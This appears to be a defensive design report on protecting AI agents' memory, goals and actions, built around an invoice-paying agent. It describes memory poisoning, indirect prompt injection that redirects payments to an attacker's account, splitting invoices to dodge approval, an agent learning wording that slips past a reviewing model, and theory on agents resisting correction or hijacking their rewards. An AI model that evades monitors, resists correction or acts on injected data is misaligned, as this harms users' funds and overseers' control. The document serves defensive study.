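Here S is the state, e is the next event and f is a fixed procedure. The agents can't write to the project files or the log. They send structured requests to an orchestrator, which is ordinary software and not a language model. For each request, the orchestrator

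1. checks the format and the limits for that type of task,
2. rejects the request if it breaks them, and records the rejection,
3. makes the permitted changes to files,
4. adds the events to the log,
5. recalculates the current state, and
6. replays the whole log and compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, with that of the stored state.

If a company ran its agent's memory this way, every note would come from an event the orchestrator had accepted. If somebody added a note directly to the stored state, the fingerprints would no longer match.

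dos Santos Filho tried the design on two software projects. The first was a web page with nine tasks. The second was a clinic's dashboard, on which four models worked for about 15 hours and had finished 31 of 50 tasks at the time of the analysis. The extra cost was small, at an estimated 200 to 500 tokens per call and less than a second per event. The orchestrator rejected nothing in either project. This suggests that current models can keep to the format, but it leaves open whether the orchestrator would stop a harmful request that is correctly formatted.

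Two details would need changing for a memory store. Dos Santos Filho wants the system to record an event before any irreversible effect, but the listed steps change files before adding to the log, so a crash in between could leave a new permission with no record of its origin. The second project's log also recorded only 5 types of event, compared with 15 in the first, so a reader has to infer some of the orchestrator's actions, such as writing files. A memory log should contain the full text of a note before and after each change so that a reviewer can compare the two versions.

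Replaying the log can confirm that the state follows from the events, but not that the events are true. If the log contains an accepted event that created the "pre-approved" note, every replay will recreate the note and the fingerprints will match.

### DeChant's rule against editing

ESAA denies agents write access mainly so that people can reconstruct what happened. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives a further reason, which is that an agent may profit from a false memory. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is concerned with episodic memories, meaning records of particular events in which the agent took part. The paper proposes four principles:

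1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. Users should be able to detach them from the rest of the system.
4. AI agents should not be able to edit them.

The fourth principle bars agents from editing their memories. DeChant accepts that a system has to shape a memory when creating it, but holds that the agent should not "add, delete, or change" its memories afterwards. Otherwise, an agent whose reward depends on what it reports from memory could increase that reward by changing the record instead of its behaviour.

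DeChant acknowledges some tension between this principle and the users' right to add and delete memories. An agent that operates a user's computer may be able to press the same delete button as the user. The two are compatible only if the system can distinguish the user from the agent, for example by requiring a password that the agent doesn't have.

The fourth principle would rule out update_existing for any store that holds the agent's record of events, if applied strictly to a nightly job. The job could still write a separate summary and leave the transcripts untouched, at least if a person decides whether the agent may use the summary. This is close to what create_new offers.

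An agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from an unaltered memory. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. Later, when asked to bake biscuits, the robot goes to the flat itself, without understanding that the owner had asked the neighbour's permission. Its memory is accurate, and no background process has altered it. Protecting the 40 approvals from editing would not stop the invoice agent from reading them as a standing permission.

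### Integrity levels

Computer security has a more general answer to the question of which information may influence which decisions. In 1977, Kenneth Biba published several sets of rules for protecting data from improper changes. Each process and each piece of data has an *integrity level*, which says how far the system trusts it to influence others. Writing i(s) for the level of a process s and i(o) for the level of some data o, the strict rules are

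s may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(s)

s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

A process may therefore write only to data at or below its own level, and may read only data at or above it. Suppose a process reads o₁ and writes what it found to o₂. Together the rules give

i(o₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(o₁)

If another process carries the information from o₂ to o₃, the same reasoning gives i(o₃) ≤ i(o₂). However many processes pass it on, the information can't reach data with a higher level than its source. Under these rules, a supplier's claim can't become a company rule just because three background jobs have rewritten it.

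The invoice company might use three levels:

- Level 3 contains the payment rules and the permissions that the finance department has granted.
- Level 2 contains internal records, including the 40 approvals, and the agent's ordinary notes.
- Level 1 contains text from outside, such as invoices and suppliers' emails.

Under the strict rules, a nightly job at level 2 can read the approvals and write "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" among the ordinary notes, but it can't write to the permissions. A payment program at level 3 can't read the note, so it sends the next large invoice to a person for approval. The same happens if the note says that finance has approved all 40 invoices. A level 2 note can't authorise a payment, so no one has to decide whether it states a fact or grants a permission.

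But the strict rules also stop the job from reading the email that names Mira as the supplier's new contact. Worse, they stop the payment program from reading invoices, which are at level 1.

### When reading lowers the level

Biba's *low-water-mark* rule permits such reading at a price. When a process reads something less trusted than itself, it drops to that level:

i(s) ← min(i(s), i(o))

It may still write only to data at or below its current level. The table follows a nightly job that starts at level 3.

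| What the job does | Its level afterwards | Where it may write |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the payment rules (level 3) | 3 | Anywhere |
| Reads the 40 approvals (level 2) | 2 | Ordinary notes and level 1 data |
| Reads the email about Mira (level 1) | 1 | Level 1 data only |
| Tries to add "pre-approved" to the permissions (level 3) | 1 | The system refuses the change |

The job would have failed to change the permissions even without the email, because the approvals had already lowered the job to level 2. It can record Mira's name, but only as level 1 information. An agent could use that note to address an email, but would need a better source before changing where it sends money.

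*ClawMMU* applies the same principle to each memory. When a job writes a note based on several sources, the note receives the lowest authority level among them, and only the memory's owner can raise it. If one supplier email contributed to a summary of 40 internal approvals, the whole summary would be at level 1.

According to Purdue University's lecture slides on Biba's models, the low-water-mark rules assume that a process won't introduce untrustworthy information itself. This assumption doesn't hold for language models, because they can invent a permission after reading only level 3 text. The company should therefore start the nightly job at level 2 or lower, whatever it will read.

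Biba also described a *ring* policy, in which levels stay fixed and any process can read anything. According to the slides, this policy assumes that processes handle their input correctly. A company that lets its nightly job read all incoming mail and still write trusted notes is assuming that a language model will handle that mail correctly.

The weakness of the low-water-mark rule is that levels only fall. Suppose 5% of sessions contain outside text. A job that reads one session has a 95% chance of keeping its level, but a job that reads 100 sessions, the maximum in Anthropic's interface, has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰). Almost every such run would end at level 1, along with all its notes, even those unrelated to the outside text. An agent that handles invoices reads outside text in nearly every session, so its jobs would fall to level 1 after fewer sessions.

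Once almost everything is at level 1, the levels no longer help anyone decide what to trust. The company could start a fresh job for each supplier, so that one email lowers the level of only that supplier's notes. But a job that reads less at a time may miss errors that show up only when comparing many sessions.

Another option is to keep outside text away from the process that needs a high level. *PerMIT* (2026) divides the work between a protected model, which directs the task, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted memory. It aims for *noninterference*, which means the trusted part should behave identically in two runs that differ only in their untrusted data. The agent therefore receives the same reply whether the quarantined model fails or finds nothing useful. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text that makes the quarantined model fail and influence the agent through the error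 message.

An invoice agent can't achieve complete noninterference, since the amount it pays has to depend on the invoice. The company can still limit this influence to a few values, such as the amount and the invoice number, and check each of them before paying. The supplier's text could then not affect whether the payment needs approval.

### Raising the level again

A useful system also needs a trusted step that can raise information to a higher level. David Clark and David Wilson described such steps in 1987, drawing on how businesses protect their accounts. Their *well-formed transaction* is a fixed procedure that users must follow to change important data, much as a bookkeeper enters each payment in two accounts that must balance. Their second principle, *separation of duty*, is that no single person can carry out every part of a sensitive change.

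The invoice company could use both principles to turn the nightly job's discovery into a real permission:

1. The job submits a proposal at level 1, with links to the 40 approvals.
2. A program checks that the approvals exist and concern the same supplier and bank account.
3. The employee who orders from the supplier confirms that regular payments make sense.
4. The head of finance sets a limit, for example 2,000 euros per invoice until 31 March, and confirms the permission through a separate login.
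5. The program writes the permission at level 3, including the limit, the bank account and both names.

The result is narrower than the job's note and expires automatically. The job's observation that someone approves these invoices every time may well be worth acting on, but neither the job nor the supplier can provide either of the two confirmations.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* bases its requirement for two independent principals on separation of duty. It also requires that an attacker who controls only untrusted data be unable to trigger the step that relaxes the rules. A system that granted permissions automatically after 40 approvals would not meet this requirement, because a supplier could send 40 small, correct invoices and then a large forged one. In the procedure above, those invoices could at most cause the job to make a proposal.

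Most information never needs such a procedure. Mira's name can stay at level 1 as long as the agent uses it only in greetings, and the note about hyphens in dates can stay at level 2. The number of proposals that reach the head of finance depends on how many actions the company reserves for level 3 information.

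## Protecting an agent's goals from being changed

The simplest way to protect an agent's goals is to give every background process read-only access to the goal store. In the invoice company, the payment rules have the highest of the three integrity levels, so no background job can change them.

The operating system can enforce such a limit. The finance department's account owns the rule file, while the agent and its nightly jobs run under other accounts that can only read it. If a job tries to raise the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros, the write fails, even if there is a plausible reason for the change. The program should also reload the file each time it summarises a long conversation, because a summary that omits the rule has the same effect as deleting it.

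This protects the wording of the rule but not the agent's beliefs about what the words cover. The rule is "ask a person before paying more than 1,000 euros". Each of the following notes could change what the agent does with an invoice for 1,800 euros:

| Note in the memory store | Words it affects | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| "The approvals assistant answers for the finance department" | "a person" | It asks another AI agent |
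| "This supplier accepts instalments" | "more than 1,000 euros" | It pays 900 euros twice |
| "We can cancel scheduled transfers until midnight" | "paying" | It schedules the transfer without asking, and nobody cancels it |

All three notes may be true, and they work as Herd described, by changing what a goal applies to. Chen and colleagues likewise hold that legitimate content can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions where it was valid. For example, the note about instalments may come from a month when the company was short of cash and the note did no harm.

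The company could write a tighter rule, such as "before paying a supplier more than 1,000 euros in any week, by any method, get approval from an employee on this list". That would close these three gaps, but the company would then also have to protect the list of employees and the records of what the agent has paid that week. A read-only rule file is easy to set up and worth having. To keep the effective goal from changing as well, the company would have to protect every fact the rule depends on, and the agent could then learn very little by itself.

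### Three ways to judge a change of goal

File permissions work only if the agent can't get around them, so some theorists have asked whether an agent might leave its goals alone even if it could change them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent would, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

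In their model, the agent has a *utility function* u, which scores what has happened so far between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent acts in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It picks the option with the highest value Q, and there are three ways to calculate that value:

Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γ V(h, π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ(h) + γ Vₜ(h, π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ(h) + γ Vₜ(h, πₜ₊₁)]

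Here E is the expected value, h is the history through this step, and V is the value of everything that follows. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later scores count for less. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the agent will have after the change. The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. The other two judge the whole future by their present utility function, and Vₜ is the value judged this way. The ignorant agent also assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, while the realistic agent accounts for how a new goal will change its actions.

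Suppose the invoice agent has two steps left and γ is 0.9. In the first step, it files a receipt, which is worth 0.5 under any goal, and it may also replace its goal with "pay invoices as fast as possible". In the second step, a large invoice arrives. Under the current goal, asking a person scores 0.8 and paying at once scores 0.2. Under the new goal, asking scores 0.1 and paying at once scores 1.

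| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.40 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and replacing it because it expects to ask a person either way. If it happens to replace the goal, it will pay at once and end up with 0.68 by its original standard.

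Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the hedonistic agent to adopt a goal that gives every situation a score of 1. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. After that, it has no reason to play well and only has to make sure that nobody reverses the change. A realistic agent would not use the bug because it can foresee that its later self would lose games.

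They prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value. The later proof also covers agents that choose freely between equally good options.

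The theorem offers less protection against background processes than it may seem to. It covers changes the agent makes to itself, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude changes made by anyone else. Changes made by a nightly job on a timer are closer to the excluded kind, since the main agent never chooses what the job writes.

The theorem also doesn't count learning as self-modification. A policy in this model takes the entire history into account, so an agent that learns from new events is still following the same policy. When the invoice agent reads "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" and pays, it changes neither its policy nor its utility function. A realistic invoice agent would refuse to rewrite the rule file, but it would still act on the note.

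### How small errors can grow

Real agents don't always find the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens to the theorem when an agent's choices can fall short of the best one by a small amount ε. If the agent can modify itself, its loss of value at step t can be as large as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

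The second term is the most that any agent can gain. The first grows with time because a loss at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹ of its size today, so a change that looks only slightly worse than the best option can lead to a large loss later. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained.

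Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. An agent that always chooses the best option by its own standards but has a slightly wrong utility function can lose at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. The loss doesn't grow because the agent never makes a change that looks worse to it, which keeps its error the same size.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any time and that no person can correct it. Designers can avoid both conditions by limiting what the agent can write and ensuring that people can still change its goals. The result is a good reason to do so, because language models make suboptimal choices and an agent's preference for keeping its goals is not enough to protect them.

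### When something else rewrites the agent

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied the case that Everitt and colleagues left out, in which the environment changes the agent. They warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognise that something else could alter its memory or the computer it runs on.

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* examines whether an agent with unlimited computing power could notice that something has altered its memory. Sometimes it could, because a record that contains an action the agent would never have taken in that situation must be false. But an environment that knows how the agent behaves can avoid leaving such an action in the record. For example, it could repeatedly let ten steps pass, delete the last five from memory and alter the last remaining observation. After 1,000 steps, the agent will remember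 500 and will have missed 100 alterations, because every action in the record is one it would have taken.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but not a false history of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could keep deceiving agents this way forever if they seek reward or accurate predictions. Only an agent that seeks knowledge could eventually detect the deception, since nobody can reliably predict what it will do. Encrypting the memory wouldn't help in every environment, since the environment also controls whether the agent can write to its memory.

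The invoice agent therefore can't check its memory by thinking harder about it. A nightly job that reads the agent's transcripts could write a false record in which the agent asks about an invoice and receives approval, as it usually does. The agent would find nothing odd in the record. It could detect the change only by comparing the record with a copy that the job can't write to.

Orseau and Ring also prove that randomness can help an agent whose memory something else controls. In their example, from the third step on, the environment gives the full reward whenever the agent's action differs from the one it took at the second step. Otherwise it gives nothing and shows the agent the same memory again. An agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way never earns anything, but one that chooses at random among four actions earns three quarters of the maximum reward on average,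 because three of the four differ from the earlier action. The example is artificial, and a company would be unlikely to want its payments to depend on chance. But the example does show that no fixed way of reasoning is best once something else controls the memory.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They also give the agent a *delusion box*, a device that lets it change what it observes. An agent that seeks reward will use the box to show itself the maximum reward at every step. After that, only a change to its program can lower its reward. In the simplified case that Ring and Orseau analyse, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to keep its program intact.

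Ring and Orseau reach this result by argument rather than formal proof, and they allow only one replacement program, which earns nothing. Still, their argument shows that an agent can come to protect its program even if nobody gave it that goal. Such an agent would resist a harmful background job, but also an engineer trying to repair the agent.

### Who may still change the goals

Realistic agents have the same drawback. Suppose late fees have become expensive, and the head of finance now wants the invoice agent to pay as fast as possible. The agent judges this change by its present goal and again gets 0.68, compared with 1.22 for keeping the goal. The calculation is the same whether the change comes from the head of finance or a faulty job, because the formula has no term for who wants the change or why.

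Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they gave it the wrong utility function and want to correct it. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. If designers want the utility function to improve as the agent learns what people value, a realistic agent may modify itself to stop learning so that it keeps its current goal. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the value it expects.

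A designer therefore shouldn't rely on the agent itself to fend off bad changes. It is safer to make the goal store read-only for the whole agent, including its main reasoning stream, and to name the people who can still write to it. In the invoice company, the access rights might look like this:

| Who or what | Read the goals | Propose a change | Make a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Yes | Yes | No |
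| Nightly job | Yes | Yes, with links to its evidence | No |
| Head of finance | Yes | Yes | Yes, once a second employee has confirmed it |
| System administrator | Yes | No | Only to restore a version that finance approved |

The access list needs the same protection as the goals, or a job could add itself to the list. The company also needs a way to stop the agent and load the new rules without the agent's cooperation. If the program reads the rule file only when a session starts, an agent in a session that runs for days could keep following the old rules.

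An agent without write access could still influence the people who have it. If the head of finance relies on the agent's weekly summary to decide whether the rules work, a summary that omits complaints might prevent a needed correction. Suppliers and employees should therefore be able to report problems to finance directly.

Giving people the final say has its own risks, such as a stolen password, so the table applies separation of duty by requiring a second employee's confirmation.

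### GOLEM and a fixed goal evaluator

A read-only file can keep the text of an agent's goals fixed, but some designers want the agent to be able to rewrite almost everything else about itself. Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, has proposed a design for such an agent, called GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture). It began as a 2010 blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The post's title came from a Chinese friend of Goertzel's, who joked that a self-modifying system needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals.

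The parent in this design is the *goal evaluator*, which is separate from the rest of the system and scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. The system replaces its own program in the following steps:

1. A searcher looks for new programs that the system could run.
2. A predictor estimates how likely each program is to lead to each possible future.
3. The goal evaluator scores those futures.
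4. A fixed program, the metaprogram, installs the candidate with the highest expected score.

The metaprogram chooses new searchers and predictors too. To compare predictors, it uses a fixed tester, which checks how well each would have predicted the events in a stored history. The expected score of a program P is

Score(P) = Σ p(W | P) · G(W)

where the sum covers all possible futures W, p is the predictor's estimate and G is the goal evaluator's score.

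Suppose the invoice agent is choosing between a cautious program, which asks about large payments, and a fast one, which doesn't. The goal evaluator gives 90 points if all payments are correct but late, 100 if correct and prompt, and −2,000 if the agent pays a forged invoice. The cautious program always scores 90. If the predictor estimates a 1% risk that the fast program will pay a forgery, the fast program scores 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 79, and the metaprogram keeps the cautious one. If a new predictor estimates the risk at 0.1%, the fast program scores 97.9 and replaces the cautious one.

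The goal evaluator is the same in both cases, so GOLEM can preserve a goal and still act very differently. The tester doesn't prevent this if the stored history contains no forgeries, because the predictor with the lower estimate will then look more accurate. GOLEM also depends on an accurate history, since a nightly job that deleted the only recorded forgery would make the more optimistic predictor look more accurate.

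Goertzel assumed that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. The goal must also include preserving the architecture. Under these conditions, Goertzel thought it likely that someone could prove the system would keep its architecture, but did not provide a proof. Four years later, the abstract of *GOLEM* (2014) still offered an "informal but careful argument" that the system may preserve its initial goals.

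Other designs require more certainty before a system changes itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites its program only after proving that the new version better serves its current goal. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a difficulty with agents that require such proofs. An agent whose reasoning about its successors is too powerful may become inconsistent and approve bad changes, while a weaker one may be unable to approve obviously good ones.

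Practical systems mostly use tests instead. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) lists several agents that rewrite their own code or skills and keep versions that do well on benchmarks. According to the paper, these gains alone don't show that a system is safe or that it improves outside the tested tasks. GOLEM's tester has the same limitation because it uses only past events.

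Goertzel thinks the hardest part is keeping the goal evaluator up to date as the world changes without losing the spirit of the original goals. If a second system updated the evaluator, it would need its own evaluator, which Goertzel calls the "Chinese Grandparent". The chain has to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or fixed code. GOLEM, like the rule file, therefore leaves the designer to decide who may change the part that is protected from everything else.

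Goertzel has since become less committed to keeping that part permanently fixed. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) compares a fixed GOLEM with an adaptive one in which experience can change everything. The fixed version should make safety easier to prove, but the adaptive version can learn more. Goertzel also finds it odd to bind an advanced system forever to requirements set by much less intelligent ones. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) looks for a middle way in which goals change at a controlled pace. An invoice agent has little need for this because the finance department can update its rules whenever necessary.

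### Removing the incentive to change a protected variable

Another approach is to train a process so that it gains nothing by changing a protected variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a variable *delicate state*. Delicate state is hard to write a good reward for, and deliberately interfering with it can easily do harm. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the reward function itself. A penalty for tampering with the reward function may not work, because the altered function might no longer contain the penalty.

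A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. To calculate the reward, the designer replaces the actual delicate state with the one that would have come about if the agent had taken some default action:

Score(a) = expected reward if the agent does a, with Z set to its value under the default action

where Z is the delicate state. The action can't improve its score by changing Z, because the calculation ignores that change.

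Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the designer scores each action as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way. It still responds to changes in the delicate state, but has no incentive to cause them.

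Developers could train a nightly job in this way. In the earlier example with 100 test invoices, the false note "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" raised the job's score from 90 to 100. If the developers treat permissions as delicate state and let the test agent read only the permissions that existed before the job ran, the score stays at 90 even with the false note. Deleting an existing rule about new bank accounts would no longer raise the score either, because the test agent would still follow the old rule.

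This works only if developers can separate the delicate state from everything else. The note about instalments would probably count as an ordinary fact about the supplier, so the job would still earn points for the payments it made possible.

The developers also have to know how the delicate state would have developed without the job's interference. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this. The most rigorous is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy policy, such as the decisions of a careful clerk. They also suggest using a rule for how the state usually changes, for example that permissions expire after a year, or keeping the state as it was at the start. Over several steps, experiments alone can't determine the exact effects, so the developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

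Even when applied correctly, the method removes only the incentive to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They tested the method in a simulated service that recommends articles, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The method reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

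A store of permissions isn't stable in this sense. The original nightly job wrote its false note because it misread 40 approvals. It gained nothing from the note, so a path-specific objective would not have prevented the mistake. Read-only access would have kept the note out of the permissions file, but not out of ordinary memory. The two methods work well together because access control stops accidental writes to the protected file, and a path-specific objective removes the reward for getting around the access control.

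The method may also ease the conflict between protecting goals and correcting them. If designers treated the goal store as delicate state when training the main agent, the agent would gain nothing by changing its goals or by preventing people from changing them. It would respond to the new rules much as the other agent responds when the path is clear. But the agent would be just as indifferent to a bad change by a background job, so the company would still have to control who can write to the store. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this use, and their stability requirement would apply here too.

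### Goals in files that the agent can edit

Some agent programs instead invite the agent to rewrite its own instructions. OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's character and principles in a file called SOUL.md. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), both the person who sets up the agent and the agent can edit such files. The default SOUL.md includes the line "This file is yours to evolve".

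Letting an agent revise its own instructions can be convenient. Most users don't know in advance how they want an assistant to behave, and an agent that learns to write shorter replies can record that without troubling anyone. But the mathematical results offer little reassurance about such edits. A language-model agent doesn't calculate any of the three values that Everitt and colleagues define, and an agent told to revise its own instructions has no fixed goal for judging each revision.

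Small edits can also add up, because the agent makes each one under the influence of the earlier ones. If each edit has a 99% chance of leaving a particular safety rule intact, the chance that the rule is still intact after 100 edits is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that edited its file at each of OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeats would make 100 edits in just over two days.

The file can also tell the agent to inform the user of any change. That is better than silence, but the change may take effect before the user reads the message. The instruction is also in the same file, so a later edit could remove it.

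It is safer to divide the file in two. The agent can freely edit one part, which covers style, such as tone and the length of replies. The other part contains the agent's goals, its limits and the instruction to report changes. Only the user can edit this part, though the agent can propose changes. The program should load the protected part last and give it priority, because otherwise the agent could override its limits by writing "act first and ask later" in the style part.

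Both parts also need a version history, and the user and the agent need separate accounts so that the history shows who made each edit.

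## Limiting the actions that background processes can start or block

A background process that can't edit an agent's goals or memories may still make it act. A timer can start the agent at three in the morning, and a hook can run a payment script whenever an invoice arrives. A helper agent can cause an action through the text it returns. If it summarises a supplier's email as "payment to the new account is due today", the main agent may treat making the payment as its next task.

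Retrieved data can also redirect a plan. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay that invoice. The agent can follow the steps the user wanted and still send the money to the attacker. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would miss the bank account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as its content.

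### A fresh model that reviews each plan

Seth Herd, who warned that memory can change an agent's alignment, proposed an *internal independent review* in 2023. Before the agent carries out a plan, the program starts a fresh copy of the language model and asks it to look for problems. Herd compares this to bringing a new person into a committee, someone who hasn't sat through the discussion that led to the plan. If the invoice agent planned to pay a supplier early, the review might go like this:

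1. One copy of the model lists ways in which the plan could fail to serve the company's goals.
2. Another names the worst side effect, such as paying a forged invoice.
3. Several more copies estimate how likely that is, and ordinary software averages their answers.
4. If the risk is too high, the agent revises the plan or asks a person.

Herd expected developers to accept such reviews because they also catch plans that wouldn't work. In 2025, he included the idea in what he called *System 2 alignment*, after a psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. The review would now come before any tool call or update to the agent's goals or memory. It could compare the change with principles written by people, and check for new beliefs about who counts as a person or new subgoals such as hiding a plan from the user.

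The amount of review would depend on an action's stakes. If the invoice agent takes 100 actions a day and a full review needs three fresh copies of the model, fully reviewing every action would take 300 calls. Only 14 calls are needed if 90 actions are harmless lookups that need no review, eight get one reviewer each, and two large payments get three each. But the system still has to judge the stakes of each action, and a memory update like "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" can look minor, so a fixed list of important files and tools is safer than the agent's own estimate.

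Herd has doubts about the proposal. Language models have blind spots, and copies of one model share them. If three reviewers each missed one bad plan in ten, all three would miss only one in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten if their blind spots were identical. Phrases in a plan, such as a claim that it is very safe and beneficial, can also sway the reviewer. The reviewer can judge only the reasoning it receives. Developers will be tempted to weaken a review that costs too much or blocks too many plans. Herd concluded in 2023 that the review alone could not make an agent trustworthy enough to run without supervision, and in 2025 he still didn't know whether the wider approach would work for very capable agents.

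A reader asked Herd whether the reviewer's verdicts would also train the agent. Herd replied that they would only block actions, because such agents didn't update their weights while in use, and he hoped this would continue. The reader doubted it would, since continuous training would make agents more capable and developers would want it. An agent trained continuously could learn to get around the reviewer. If the reviewer vetoed "pay the supplier without asking" but allowed "complete the routine transfer", training on completed tasks would favour the second wording, even though both describe the same payment.

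The reader's alternative was to train the planning part of the agent in advance and then freeze it, so that no verdict could affect its weights. Verdicts could still affect the agent through its memory store. A nightly job that reads the transcripts could identify which plans passed and write "describe payments as routine transfers" to memory. The company could keep the verdicts out of the transcripts, but then the agent might propose the same bad plan every day.

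### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the data

A reviewer has to notice that something has redirected the plan. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) instead completes the plan before the agent reads anything that could redirect it. Like PerMIT, it divides the work between two language models. The privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request, and the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads outside text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting:

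1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing the email.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns only an email address.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is on a list of trusted ones, the message goes out. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

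Willison had proposed the two models in 2023, but without the tracking in the last two steps. In that design, an attacker could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The reminder would then go to the attacker, even though the plan had not changed.

The invoice agent's plan could be to read the invoice, compare the bank account with the company's records, and then pay the invoice if it is for 1,000 euros or less and ask first if it is for more. A supplier's text can't add a step to this plan, but it can influence which step comes next. For example, a supplier could avoid the question by sending two invoices for 990 euros each. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*.

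Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, saw an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without its policies. The user had asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. The more actions a fixed plan allows, therefore, the less it restricts the agent.

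### How many tasks agents still complete

Most measurements of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in areas such as email and banking, into which researchers insert hidden instructions. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Turning on the policies reduced the share of runs it completed from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with another. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the policies on. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, though the adapted CaMeL had the lowest rate of successful attacks.

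Part of this loss happens because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this part on 112 industrial tasks by comparing CaMeL without policies to agents that didn't use CaMeL. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, so better models may reduce the loss.

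The policies cause the rest, and better models may not help much. Many legitimate tasks require outside data to determine an action, and an agent that handles invoices does such tasks routinely. A user might also ask an agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send 50 dollars. Any rule that stops untrusted data from reaching a payment will block this request.

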